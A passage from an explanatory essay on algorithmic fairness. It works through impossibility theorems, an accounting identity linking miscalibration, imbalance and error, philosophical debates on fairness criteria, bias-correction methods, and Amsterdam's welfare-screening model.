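The balance conditions make *x* and *y* the same for both groups. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, we need both *x* = 1 − *y* and *x* = (1 − *y*)/4. Then 1 − *y* equals a quarter of itself, so it must be zero, which gives *y* = 1 and *x* = 0. Everyone who has the outcome must score 1 and everyone else must score 0, which is perfect prediction. The same argument works for any two different base rates, since the odds *p*/(1 − *p*) will differ. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and other solutions are possible.

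One such solution is to give everybody the base rate as their score. This meets all three conditions but doesn't help a judge distinguish between individuals. More useful scores may also meet them, but equal base rates don't guarantee it. Suppose half of each group reoffends, and a tool predicts group A perfectly but can't distinguish reoffenders from others in group B, so it gives everyone in group B a score of 0.5. The scores are calibrated in both groups, but the average score for reoffenders is 1 in group A and 0.5 in group B.

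Calibration also conflicts with demographic parity. Calibrated scores average 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B because those are the groups' base rates. Even a perfect predictor would violate demographic parity, since it would flag 50% of group A and 20% of group B.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume very little about how anyone arrives at the scores. The method may use group membership or ignore it, and it may involve chance. They even assume that it knows the exact probability of the outcome for every combination of recorded characteristics, which is more than any real model knows. So better fitting to the same inputs can't remove the conflict. It would take new information that made each person's outcome certain. (Meeting the conditions only approximately is a separate matter, though here too the theorem has a version that sets limits.)

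### How much imbalance and miscalibration there must be

The theorem says that a score must break at least one condition, but not by how much. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, supply an equation for the amount. It applies to any score that is calibrated *overall*, which means that among all the people with score *z*, both groups together, a share *z* have the outcome. The outcome has to be yes or no. For a score like this,

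*C* + *B* = MSE × *D*

The terms are:

- *C*, the weighted miscalibration. For each score, take the share of group A with the outcome minus the share of group B with the outcome. Multiply by the weight for that score and add up.
- *B*, the weighted imbalance. Among people with the outcome, take group A's average score minus group B's. Do the same for people without the outcome. Multiply each by its weight and add up.
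- MSE, the mean squared error of the score.
- *D*, group A's share of the people with the outcome minus its share of the people without it. This is zero when the base rates are equal.

The weight for a slice of the population, such as everyone with a particular score, is the slice's share of the population multiplied by *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is group A's share of the slice. A gap therefore counts most in slices that are large and evenly split between the groups.

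The proof uses the law of total covariance. If we divide a population into slices, the covariance of two quantities equals the average covariance within the slices plus the covariance of their slice averages. Let *Y* be the outcome, *Z* the score, and *G* a variable that is 1 for group A and 0 for group B.

1. Inside a slice, the covariance of *G* with another quantity is the gap between the groups multiplied by *a*(1 − *a*). So *C* is the average covariance of *Y* and *G* among people with the same score, and *B* is the average covariance of *Z* and *G* among people with the same outcome.
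2. Slice the population by score. Because the score is calibrated overall, the average of *Y* in each slice is just *Z*, so Cov(*Y*, *G*) = *C* + Cov(*Z*, *G*).
3. Now slice by outcome. This gives Cov(*Z*, *G*) = *B* + the covariance of the slice averages of *Z* and *G*. There are only two slices, so that last covariance is Var(*Y*) × *m* × *D*, where *m* is the average score of people with the outcome minus that of people without it.
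4. Cov(*Y*, *G*) is Var(*Y*) × *D*, again because *Y* has two values. Combining the steps gives *C* + *B* = Var(*Y*) × (1 − *m*) × *D*.
5. For a score that is calibrated overall, *m* = Var(*Z*)/Var(*Y*) and MSE = Var(*Y*) − Var(*Z*). So Var(*Y*) × (1 − *m*) is the mean squared error, which completes the proof.

Elzayn and Goldin also give a version for yes-or-no tools, which we can check on the tool with equal PPV and FNR. Across both groups, 560 of the 700 flagged people reoffend, so a flag counts as a score of 0.8. Of the 1,300 people without a flag, 140 reoffend, so having no flag counts as a score of 0.108.

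Miscalibration, *C*, comes entirely from unflagged people, because 80% of flagged people reoffend in each group. Among unflagged people, 20% of group A and 5% of group B reoffend, a gap of 0.15. The 1,300 unflagged people, 500 from group A and 800 from group B, make up 65% of the population, so the gap's weight is 0.65 × (500/1,300) × (800/1,300) = 0.1538. Multiplying the gap by its weight gives *C* = 0.0231.

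*Imbalance.* The tool flags 80% of reoffenders in each group, so reoffenders in both groups have the same average score. Among people who do not reoffend, it flags 20% of group A and 5% of group B. A flag raises the score by 0.8 − 0.108 = 0.692, so the average scores of non-reoffenders in the two groups differ by 0.15 × 0.692 = 0.104. Non-reoffenders also number 1,300, with 500 from group A, so the weight is again 0.1538. Multiplying the difference by the weight gives *B* = 0.0160.

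*The other side of the equation.* The mean squared error is 0.35 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.65 × 0.108 × 0.892 = 0.1185. Group A supplies 500 of the 700 reoffenders and 500 of the 1,300 others, so *D* = 0.7143 − 0.3846 = 0.3297. Both sides agree:

0.0231 + 0.0160 = 0.1185 × 0.3297 = 0.0391

Now suppose the court corrects the miscalibration by giving people without a flag their own group's rate, 0.20 in group A and 0.05 in group B. The scores become calibrated within groups, so *C* is zero. They also become slightly more accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.115, which lowers the total to 0.115 × 0.3297 = 0.0379, all of it now imbalance. The average score of people who do not reoffend is now 0.32 in group A and 0.09 in group B, so the gap between the groups has more than doubled, from 0.104 to 0.23.

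Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem follows. If a score meets all three of their conditions, *C* and *B* are zero, so either the mean squared error or *D* must also be zero.

Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget". They conclude that accuracy and fairness go together, since a more accurate score leaves less unfairness to divide between miscalibration and imbalance. In tests on four public datasets, including COMPAS, they gave models more and more inputs. Total unfairness fell as the error fell, closely following the equation.

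But the word "budget" can mislead because gaps in favour of group A and gaps in favour of group B have opposite signs and cancel out, as the paper acknowledges. A total of zero could be the sum of a miscalibration of 0.05 and an imbalance of −0.05. A more accurate score therefore guarantees a smaller net total, but it could still treat some people worse than before.

### What an impartial optimiser cannot do

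All of these results take the recorded outcome as given, and for COMPAS that outcome is a new arrest. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015 in which police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many people recorded as not reoffending may have done so. If police catch reoffenders in one group more often, the recorded base rates will exaggerate a real difference in reoffending or show one that doesn't exist. Suppose 500 people in each group reoffend, and police arrest all of those in group A but only 200 of those in group B. The recorded base rates would be 0.5 and 0.2, as in the example, and an auditor would find a conflict that need not exist for actual reoffending. A better measure of reoffending might remove the conflict, but not if the true base rates differ.

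When base rates differ between groups and predictions are imperfect, no optimisation procedure can produce a score that is both calibrated within groups and balanced between them. A designer can set the procedure to satisfy one criterion exactly or to trade one off against another, and it will find the best solution for that goal, but it has no basis for choosing the goal. This is a serious problem for the fourth premise of the argument for bias-free optimisation, which assumes that a procedure without prejudice, working on facts, will produce an impartial answer, because any score it produces will leave some people with a complaint that the data support.

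Kleinberg and colleagues stress that their result holds whether the scores come from an algorithm or from human decision-makers. A panel of judges who estimated each defendant's risk without prejudice would face the same choice between definitions of fairness. Replacing the judges with software, or a biased programmer with a fair one, would not remove that choice.

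## How much the conflict matters and which definition counts as fairness

The impossibility theorems are about exact equality. Few courts would object if a tool wrongly flagged 17% of one group and 15% of another, so a designer who can't satisfy every definition of fairness might still come close enough to all of them.

### Coming close to every definition

Take two groups in which 50% and 40% of people have the outcome. If a tool has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 80% and a false negative rate of 20% in both, Chouldechova's equation makes the false positive rates 20% and 13%. Small differences in the other two measures can absorb most of that gap:

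| | Group A | Group B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | 82% | 78% | 4 |
| False negative rate | 22% | 18% | 4 |
| False positive rate | 17% | 15% | 2 |

If only 20% of group B have the outcome, the same adjustments leave false positive rates of 17% and 6%, a gap that is much harder to overlook.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, looked for near-solutions of this kind in five datasets, including Ukrainian school exams, Taiwanese loans and US census records. They tested 32 combinations of an outcome and a way of dividing people into groups. For each combination, a program searched for a set of people to select that kept the difference between groups on each of the three measures within a small margin, typically five points. In 29 of the 32, it found such a set for at least one number of people selected.

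The search usually succeeded when base rates differed by less than about 10 points, and it was easier when the rates were close to 50%. For commuting time, base rates ranged from 49% to 69% across racial groups, and suitable sets existed when the program selected between 5% and 55% of people. For a German exam, the rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones. This gap is slightly smaller, but no suitable set of any size existed.

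These results are less encouraging than they look, because the program knew everyone's true outcome and could choose which mistakes to make, while a real model has to work from its inputs. Bell and colleagues reason that if a suitable set exists, some model could select it, but their example of such a model looks people up by their position in the dataset. They don't explain how a developer would find a usable model. Their experiment shows that near-equality is often mathematically possible, but not that developers can achieve it.

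A tolerance in percentage points can also hide a large disparity. False positive rates of 1% and 6% are only five points apart, but people in one group are six times as likely to be wrongly flagged. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) therefore compares groups by the ratio of their costs.

Changing the data until the base rates match doesn't necessarily help either. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites an experiment by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data this way. The result looked equal on the usual measures, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%.

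*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves a more general limit, which applies even when base rates are equal. Most fairness criteria compare an average between two groups, such as the average score or the share above a threshold. Any finite list of averages can match while the groups still differ in some other way. For example, everyone in group A might score 0.5, while half of group B scores 0.2 and the other half 0.8. The average scores are equal, but a threshold of 0.6 selects nobody from A and half of B. An auditor can add a check at that threshold, but other groups could pass both checks and still differ in another way.

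So no one can use a checklist to certify that a system treats two groups alike in every respect. Philosophers disagree about whether every remaining difference is unfair.

### Outcomes measured on a scale

The theorems also assume that the outcome is yes or no. Elzayn and Goldin constructed a case in which the outcome is measured on a scale and the conflict disappears, even though the groups differ and the predictions are imperfect.

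Suppose job performance is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A test shows only whether someone is in the top half. The best available score is 0.75 for people in the top half and 0.25 for everyone else, since those are the average performance in each half. Group A makes up 90% of the top half and 10% of the bottom half, and within each half performance is unrelated to group.

This score is calibrated within groups, because people who score 0.75 have an average performance of 0.75 in both groups. It is also balanced, so anyone whose performance is 0.6 scores 0.75 in either group. Yet average performance is 0.70 in group A (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25) and 0.30 in group B.

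The conflict returns as soon as the employer asks a yes-or-no question that the test can't answer, such as whether someone's performance is above 0.75. With 1,000 people in each group, the numbers are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.75, performance above 0.75 | 450 | 50 |
| Score 0.75, performance 0.75 or below | 450 | 50 |
| Score 0.25 | 100 | 900 |

If the employer recommends everyone with the higher score, half of the recommendations in each group are correct. But it recommends 450 of the 550 weaker performers in group A (82%) and 50 of the 950 in group B (5%).

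Elzayn and Goldin also proved that the conflict returns for outcomes on a scale when two conditions hold: group A's share of people only rises, or only falls, as the outcome increases, and the average score never changes faster than the outcome. Their example breaks the second condition, since the score jumps from 0.25 to 0.75 when performance passes 0.5. Many models pull their predictions towards the average, which makes such jumps less likely. The exception offers little help in hiring, lending and bail, because those decisions all end in a yes or a no.

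### Whether fairness costs accuracy

People often assume that a designer has to give up accuracy to get fairness, because an optimiser that can choose any rule will do at least as well as one limited to fair rules. Among the four tools compared earlier for groups with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, the one with equal PPVs and equal false negative rates misclassifies 280 of 2,000 people, while the one with equal PPVs and equal flag rates misclassifies 460.

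Elzayn and Goldin argue the opposite, because in their equation the net total of miscalibration and imbalance shrinks as the score becomes more accurate. Bell and colleagues likewise found more near-solutions when they assumed more reliable predictions.

Both positions are correct, because they answer different questions. Someone who has to work with fixed information usually loses accuracy by adding a constraint. Someone who gets better information can improve accuracy and reduce the total at the same time. When Elzayn and Goldin penalised a model of the COMPAS data for imbalance among people who reoffended, that imbalance fell, but miscalibration grew, accuracy dropped and the total rose. (For outcomes on a scale the link is looser, and a more accurate score can increase the total.)

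Better prediction can still widen the visible gap between groups. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues compared machine learning with traditional models for predicting default on US mortgages. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from a switch to machine learning, and the gap in interest rates between groups grew in the researchers' model of the credit market.

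This is compatible with Elzayn and Goldin's equation because the gap in average scores isn't part of their total. For two groups of equal size and a score that is calibrated overall, the proof of the equation implies that

gap in average scores = gap in base rates − 4*C*

where *C* is net miscalibration. Take the groups with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2 again, and suppose that the outcome is defaulting on a loan and that interest rates follow the scores:

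| Score | Mean squared error | Miscalibration plus imbalance | Gap in average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 for everyone | 0.228 | 0.075 | 0 |
| 0.80 with a flag, 0.108 without | 0.118 | 0.039 | 0.21 |
| 0.80 with a flag, own group's rate without | 0.115 | 0.038 | 0.30 |
| Perfect prediction | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

A lender that knows nothing about individuals charges everyone the same. As its predictions improve, the total of its calibration and balance gaps falls to zero, but the gap between the groups' average scores grows until it equals the gap in base rates. A lender with perfect predictions is therefore fair by calibration and balance but not by demographic parity, which the uninformed lender satisfies. If group A defaults more often because of past discrimination, better predictions make its members' charges reflect the effects of that discrimination more accurately.

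Than's three "No-Free-Fairness" theorems set further limits, each under its own assumptions. The first assumes that even the best possible rule makes some errors about a group. Suppose a hospital can't misdiagnose fewer than 10% of patients in a group that makes up a fifth of the total, but could get the error rate for everyone else down to 2%. Its overall error rate would be 3.6%. To equalise the error rates, it would have to misdiagnose at least 10% of everybody. Than's summary of the theorem, that any rule is "either bad or unfair", is too strong, since there is no trade-off if the unavoidable error is the same in both groups.

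The second theorem applies to yes-or-no predictions when a perfect rule exists but the learner has only a finite sample. Than shows that, in the worst case, the expected ratio of one group's error rate to the other's is at least 1/4, with a floor that stops tiny error rates from inflating the ratio. This bound doesn't rule out equal error rates, since they would give a ratio of 1. Than is more persuasive on the practical point that small groups supply few examples, so a model can learn less about them even from flawless data.

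The third theorem assumes that the developer has chosen a type of model too simple to fit one group well. More data won't fix this, though a richer model might. Than does not settle how severe these effects are in real systems.

### Hedden's coins

Nearly everyone in these debates treats each definition as something worth satisfying. The philosopher Brian Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that most of them aren't requirements of fairness at all, so failing to satisfy them together is no dilemma. His argument has three premises:

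1. If a perfectly fair predictor can violate a criterion, fairness does not require that criterion.
2. The predictor in his example is perfectly fair.
3. It violates every criterion on his list of eleven except calibration within groups.

In the example, each person gets a coin at random, and each coin has a label stating its true chance of landing heads. People then go at random into room A or room B. The predictor uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. Nobody could predict better, and the rooms play no part in the prediction, either directly or through a proxy.

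Suppose room A contains 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B contains 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land as often as their labels predict, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 (30%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
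| False negative rate | 1 of 10 (10%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Positive predictive value | 9 of 12 (75%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Average score of people who got heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who got tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The measures differ because room A's coins are further from 0.5, so the predictor makes fewer mistakes there. Smola and Smola rely on the same mathematical fact, that two groups can share a base rate and still differ in how risk is distributed. They count such differences as unfairness that a checklist missed, whereas Hedden concludes that the items on the checklist are not requirements for fairness.

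Calibration is the only criterion Hedden considers necessary for fairness, because he thinks a score should mean the same thing in every group. He doesn't think it is sufficient, and he accepts that violating the other criteria can be evidence that something is wrong.

### Objections to the argument

Critics mostly attack the second premise or its relevance. *People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023) summarises a reply, written with Viganò and other colleagues, arguing that morally different kinds of prediction call for different fairness constraints. One clear difference is that a coin's label gives all there is to know about its chances, while a defendant's file contains only what a court or company happened to record. The defendant's score reflects how other people with similar files behaved.

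Hedden anticipates part of this. He grants that rooms, unlike races, have no history of oppression and don't affect what people are like, but says that one counterexample is enough to show that a criterion isn't necessary. He also offers a version without coins, which assigns people to rooms at random and uses any calibrated predictor of reoffending or default, even one whose inputs reflect an unjust society. The error rates may differ between the rooms, but nobody has been treated unfairly because of their room.

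This is a good answer if fairness makes the same demands for every possible way of dividing people. Several philosophers deny that it does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lazar and Stone hold that past injustice can give us reasons, which would not apply in every possible world, to care about how well a model performs for a particular group. On their view, a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and developers could improve its accuracy for that group without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. The example of the random rooms can't refute this view, because the people in neither room are disadvantaged.

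Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, criticises calibration, the criterion that Hedden keeps. Everyone belongs to many groups, and a score that is calibrated for some of them won't be calibrated for others. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white defendants score 0.5, and 50 in each group reoffend, so the score is calibrated by race. If each group has 60 men, 36 of whom reoffend, and 40 women, 14 of whom reoffend, the score understates the risk for men (60%) and overstates it for women (35%). A Black woman who scores 0.5 therefore can't infer what her score means from its calibration by race.

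Considering sex as well would fix this case but not the general problem. Hu points out that no imperfect predictor can be calibrated for every group, because its score won't be calibrated for a group made up only of the people it got wrong.

A defender can reply that nobody cares about such artificial groups. Eva, another philosopher who judges scores by how well they reflect the facts, accepts that we are likely to care only about socially significant groups. The reply is sensible, but it weakens the argument about rooms, because if we need social facts to decide which groups calibration should cover, it is harder to insist that they are irrelevant to the other criteria.

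Calibration can also conflict with ignoring group membership. Hedden imagines people with unlabelled coins, where each coin in room A has a 0.1 chance of landing heads and each coin in room B has a 0.3 chance. A score can be calibrated for each room only if it takes the room into account. Hedden would rather use group membership than give up calibration, and Wisconsin made the same choice when it adopted separate risk tools for men and women.

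### The case for comparing error rates

Calibration is a weak safeguard on its own because a calibrated score can still fail to make useful distinctions between people. The tool described earlier that predicted group A perfectly and gave everyone in group B a 0.5 was calibrated for both. If those were loan applicants, reliable borrowers in group B would get the same score as unreliable ones. Comparing the average scores of reliable borrowers in each group would reveal the problem.

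According to the encyclopedia, Grant sees a similar problem in ordinary data. Living in a poor neighbourhood predicts failure to repay, so poor people who would repay have trouble showing that they differ from their neighbours. Grant calls this "evidentiary unfairness". A calibrated score can't correct it, because the score is right only on average about people whose records look the same.

Deborah Hellman, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, argues more narrowly that fairness requires giving each kind of mistake the same weight for Black defendants as for white ones. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS made 1.5 false positives for every false negative among Black defendants, but 0.76 among white defendants. The tool appears to have given more weight to missing a Black reoffender than to missing a white one.

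Hellman treats such a difference as a sign of unfairness, not proof of it, because the ratio also depends on how common the outcome is in each group. Suppose everyone's risk is either 0.6 or 0.4, and a court flags anyone above 0.5:

| | Risk 0.6 | Risk 0.4 | False positives | False negatives | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 people | 200 people | 320 | 80 | 4 |
| Group B | 200 people | 800 people | 80 | 320 | 0.25 |

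The court uses the same threshold for both groups, so it gives each kind of mistake the same weight in both, yet the ratio is 16 times as high in group A. The COMPAS ratios are therefore a reason to investigate, but they can't by themselves show that anyone weighed the mistakes unequally.

Making the rates equal can also do harm. In the earlier comparison of tools, raising group B's false positive rate from 5% to 20% to match group A's meant wrongly flagging another 120 people in group B, without helping anyone in group A. In *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, an announcement of two of his talks, the statistician Sharad Goel warns that equal error rates can hurt the groups they are meant to protect. He considers calibration desirable too, but little guarantee of equitable decisions.

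Another response is to change the definitions so that they are compatible. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a weaker form of calibration, called Spanning, that can hold alongside equal error rates outside trivial cases. But someone who needs a score to mean the same thing in both groups may not accept the weaker condition.

Hedden's argument refutes the claim that unequal error rates are unfair in themselves. But it does not show that a predictor with unequal error rates is fair, because in real cases no label states a person's true chance of the predicted outcome. Error rates remain one of the few ways an outsider can find out whether a model uses poor inputs for one group or draws too few distinctions within that group.

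### Choices that the mathematics leaves open

People who agree on the theorems and the facts of a case still have to decide how bad each mistake is, and for whom. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. According to the encyclopedia, Long holds that fairness requires giving equal weight to the risk and harm of errors for each group, and that the threshold for acting should differ where an error does more harm to one group.

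Under the threshold formula from earlier, a court should detain defendants whose risk is above 0.5 if wrongly detaining someone is as bad as wrongly releasing them. If detention does twice as much harm to defendants who would lose their job or home, their threshold should be 2/(2 + 1) = 0.67. Whether the court detains a defendant with a risk of 0.6 would then depend on their circumstances. Setting these thresholds by race would be disparate treatment, even if the average harm differed by race. The court can avoid this by using each defendant's circumstances instead, but it must then decide which hardships count.

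The designer must also decide where to address an unfair result. Hedden compares prediction to congestion charging, which reduces traffic but costs poorer drivers a larger share of their income. A city could weaken the charge, or keep it and cut taxes for low earners. Likewise, a lender with accurate scores could adjust the scores, use different thresholds, or change neither while the government deals with the poverty that leads to defaults.

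That last option is the most attractive in theory, but it depends on someone else acting. If nobody does, borrowers with low scores bear all the harm of an injustice that the lender has measured correctly. The lender is then making a moral choice whether it keeps the accurate scores or changes them.

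## Methods for correcting a biased model and what they change

A lender, employer or city can intervene at several points to change its model's results. Choosing a better target for the model to predict may change them most, as it did for the health program that used cost as a measure of illness, but this requires better records. Otherwise, the developer can adjust the data before training, add a condition to the training, or change how the model's scores determine decisions.

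### Reweighting past cases

Reweighting makes some past cases count for more than others. For a case from group *g* with label *y*, the weight is

*w*(*g*, *y*) = P(*g*) × P(*y*) / P(*g*, *y*)

The top of the fraction is the share of cases that would have this group and label if the two were unrelated. The bottom is the share that actually have them. The fitting procedure then multiplies each case's loss by its weight. For two groups of 1,000, with 500 and 200 positive labels, the weights are:

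| Cases | Number | Weight | Number × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, positive | 500 | 0.5 × 0.35/0.25 = 0.7 | 350 |
| Group A, negative | 500 | 0.5 × 0.65/0.25 = 1.3 | 650 |
| Group B, positive | 200 | 0.5 × 0.35/0.10 = 1.75 | 350 |
| Group B, negative | 800 | 0.5 × 0.65/0.40 = 0.8125 | 650 |

After weighting, 35% of each group has a positive label, so the model gains nothing by working out who belongs to which group.

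We can apply this formula to the firm that hired 40% of its applicants from group A and 10% from group B. A model that used only postcodes scored the north of the city at 0.34 and the south at 0.16. The formula gives each hire a weight of 0.625 in group A and 2.5 in group B, and each rejection a weight of 1.25 in group A and 0.833 in group B. The north's 32 hires from A and 2 from B now count as 20 + 5 = 25, and its rejections count as 60 + 15 = 75. The south's totals are the same, so both postcodes score 0.25.

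In this example, reweighting removes the gap in average scores only because postcode made no difference to hiring within either group. If the firm preferred experienced applicants in both groups, and group A had more of them, the reweighted model would still score group A higher on average.

Reweighting also treats the whole link between group and label as an error. That makes sense if prejudiced recruiters produced the labels. But if half of group A and a fifth of group B really have the outcome, a reweighted model with no other useful inputs would predict 35% for everyone, which is too low for group A and too high for group B.

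### Penalising a gap during training

A developer can instead leave the data alone and change what the procedure minimises:

minimise over θ: average loss + λ × gap

The gap can be any difference between groups that the developer wants to reduce, and λ sets how much it counts. Take the earlier choice between two rules for 900 applicants from group A and 100 from group B:

| | Errors in group A | Errors in group B | Overall error rate | Gap in error rates |
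|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rule | 45 (5%) | 40 (40%) | 8.5% | 35 points |
| Second rule | 90 (10%) | 10 (10%) | 10% | 0 |

Without a penalty, the procedure picks the first rule. With one, it picks the second if 0.10 < 0.085 + 0.35λ, that is, if λ is above about 0.043. The switch prevents 30 errors in group B and causes 45 more in group A. The developer decides whether that trade-off is worthwhile when setting λ.

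A constraint works similarly, but it sets the largest gap allowed instead of penalising the gap. Fairlearn, a free software toolkit, can do this with an algorithm called *exponentiated gradient*. The algorithm trains a model, measures the gap, increases the penalty for errors that contribute to it, and repeats this until the gap is within the limit.

Reweighting and penalties both require the developer to know which group each past applicant belonged to. The finished model can score new applicants without this information, so it can still meet the condition for equal treatment.

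### A separate threshold for each group

The third method leaves the model as it is and changes the threshold. Suppose a firm has 100 applicants from each group, and the scores are calibrated:

| Score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.2 | 30 | 60 |

With a threshold of 0.6 for everybody, the firm selects 40 people from group A and 10 from group B. If it lowers the threshold for group B to 0.4, it selects 40 from each and achieves demographic parity. The firm could instead look for thresholds that equalise the groups' error rates, if necessary choosing at random among people with the same score.

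If two applicants both score 0.5, the firm selects the one from group B and rejects the one from group A only because of their group. This is disparate treatment, and the firm can't avoid it by hiding group membership, because the software needs that information to apply the right threshold. The two thresholds also imply different weights for the same mistake. By the formula for thresholds, 0.6 is right if a bad recommendation does 1.5 times as much harm as a missed good applicant, and 0.4 is right if it does two-thirds as much.

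In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from setting different cut-off scores on employment tests by race or sex. A firm that did this with a screening model would take a serious legal risk.

Group thresholds are easier to defend when the scores are wrong. In the example where supervisors' low ratings lowered women's scores by eight points, a firm that knew the size of the error could correct it exactly by setting the threshold eight points lower for women. The software would still use sex in its decisions, but men and women of the same ability would get the same decision.

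### Choosing among equally accurate models

The same data often support many models that are about equally accurate but make different mistakes. For example, suppose that 50 of 100 applicants in each group would do a job well, and a firm has two models:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Errors in total | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60 (45 good, 15 bad) | 40 (35 good, 5 bad) | 40 of 200 | 0.67 |
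| Model 2 | 50 (40 good, 10 bad) | 50 (40 good, 10 bad) | 40 of 200 | 1.00 |

To search for a less discriminatory model, a developer trains many versions with different inputs, settings or random starting points, and discards any that are clearly less accurate than the best one. A firm that looked only at accuracy might use any of the rest, but the developer compares the gaps between groups in each and keeps the model with the smallest.

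US employers have a legal reason to search for a less discriminatory alternative, since they can lose a disparate-impact case if one exists. The chosen model also applies the same rule to everyone.

But the smallest measured gap may be partly due to luck. Suppose 20 models would each select 50% of group A and 40% of group B in the long run, and a developer tests them on 100 people from each group. Each measured gap has a standard error of 7 percentage points. If the models' sampling errors were independent, there would be about an 80% chance that at least one model showed no gap or a reversed one. The developer therefore has to test the chosen model again on people whose data were not used to choose it.

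The search also depends on the labels. If prejudiced managers recorded good workers in group B as bad ones, a model that judged those workers correctly would look inaccurate, and the developer might discard it.

### What ready-made corrections do

Elzayn and Goldin tested nine corrections from Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, another free toolkit. The corrections included reweighting, constrained training and methods that adjust decisions after training, one of which favours the disadvantaged group only when the model is uncertain. The researchers used the COMPAS records and three other datasets, on US incomes, German loans and a Portuguese bank's marketing.

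Corrections that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another. Many also made the model less accurate, and the accounting identity then implies a larger net total of miscalibration and imbalance. When the researchers penalised the gap in average scores among COMPAS defendants who reoffended, the gap among those who did not reoffend reversed direction. On some other datasets, the two gaps shrank together.

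A correction can be worth making even if it produces a larger total. A court might reasonably accept more miscalibration to reduce false flags if it thinks false flags do more harm than miscalibration. The test also measures accuracy against the recorded labels, so if arrests are a biased record of reoffending, a correction that brought scores closer to actual reoffending could count as a loss of accuracy.

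### Balanced shortlists and the managers who hire from them

A correction may also have less effect than expected because the model makes only one of the decisions. In *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025) studied a common policy in which software shortlists equal numbers of men and women, and a manager then hires from the shortlist without regard to sex. They used records of nearly 800,000 applications to 3,608 jobs at eight US technology companies.

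Shortlisting equal numbers of men and women achieves less when the software's criteria are similar to the hiring manager's. Suppose 700 men and 300 women apply, both groups have the same spread of ability, and the software shortlists the best 50 of each. It takes the top 7% of men but the top 17% of women, so the men on the list have higher scores on average, and a manager with similar criteria will tend to prefer them.

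If the manager ranks people exactly as the software does and hires ten, those ten will be the top ten of all 1,000 applicants. We would expect seven men and three women, the same as without the policy. The extra women on the shortlist have lower scores, and the manager rejects them on the same criteria the software uses. If the manager instead looks for qualities unrelated to the software's score, the men have no advantage at this stage, and we would expect five men and five women.

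Real jobs fall between these extremes. Parasurama and Ipeirotis trained one model to imitate the companies' screeners and another to imitate the managers who held first interviews. The average correlation between the two models' scores was 0.43. They then simulated the policy for jobs where women were a minority of applicants:

| Jobs | Women among applicants | Women on the shortlist | Women among hires (simulated) |
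|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service and account management | 38% | 50% | 47% |
| Finance and accounting | 35% | 50% | 45% |
| Engineering and technical | 23% | 50% | 36% |
| All jobs | 31% | 50% | 41% |

Overall, about half of the increase in women's share of the shortlist carried through to hiring, which left hires well short of parity. Women made up 50% of the shortlist but 36% of engineering hires. An observer might blame prejudiced managers for that drop, even though the simulated managers had no prejudice.

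These figures may understate what the policy can do. Both models judged applicants from the same résumés and job details, whereas a real manager also learns things in an interview. If the true correlation is lower, more of the increase will remain. The simulation assumes that the policy doesn't change how managers judge women and that later interviews are unbiased.

The researchers propose software that still shortlists equal numbers of men and women but chooses those whom the manager is likely to rate similarly. In further simulations, this led to the highest share of women among hires, with little loss of quality. The researchers generated the quality scores themselves because the companies' records did not include job performance.

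Requiring demographic parity on the shortlist reduced the share of women hired. The companies' screeners had been shortlisting women at a higher rate than men, and the constraint removed that difference. A firm that adds a fairness constraint without first checking which group it already shortlists at a higher rate can therefore harm the group it meant to help.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to correct a model that made decisions about real people, and it let journalists examine the results. When residents apply for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can refer an application to investigators, who may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes reporting by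 MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and treat groups more fairly than caseworkers did. It had reason to be careful, because a national system for detecting fraud in childcare benefits had contributed to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

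The city took many of the precautions that experts recommend:

- The model was an *explainable boosting machine*, a type designed to let people see how each input affects a score.
- It used 15 inputs, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age. The developers also tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.
- The city assessed the effects on privacy and human rights, and consulted its data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte.
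- Staff would check every flag before starting an investigation, and another employee would make the final decision, according to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the model.

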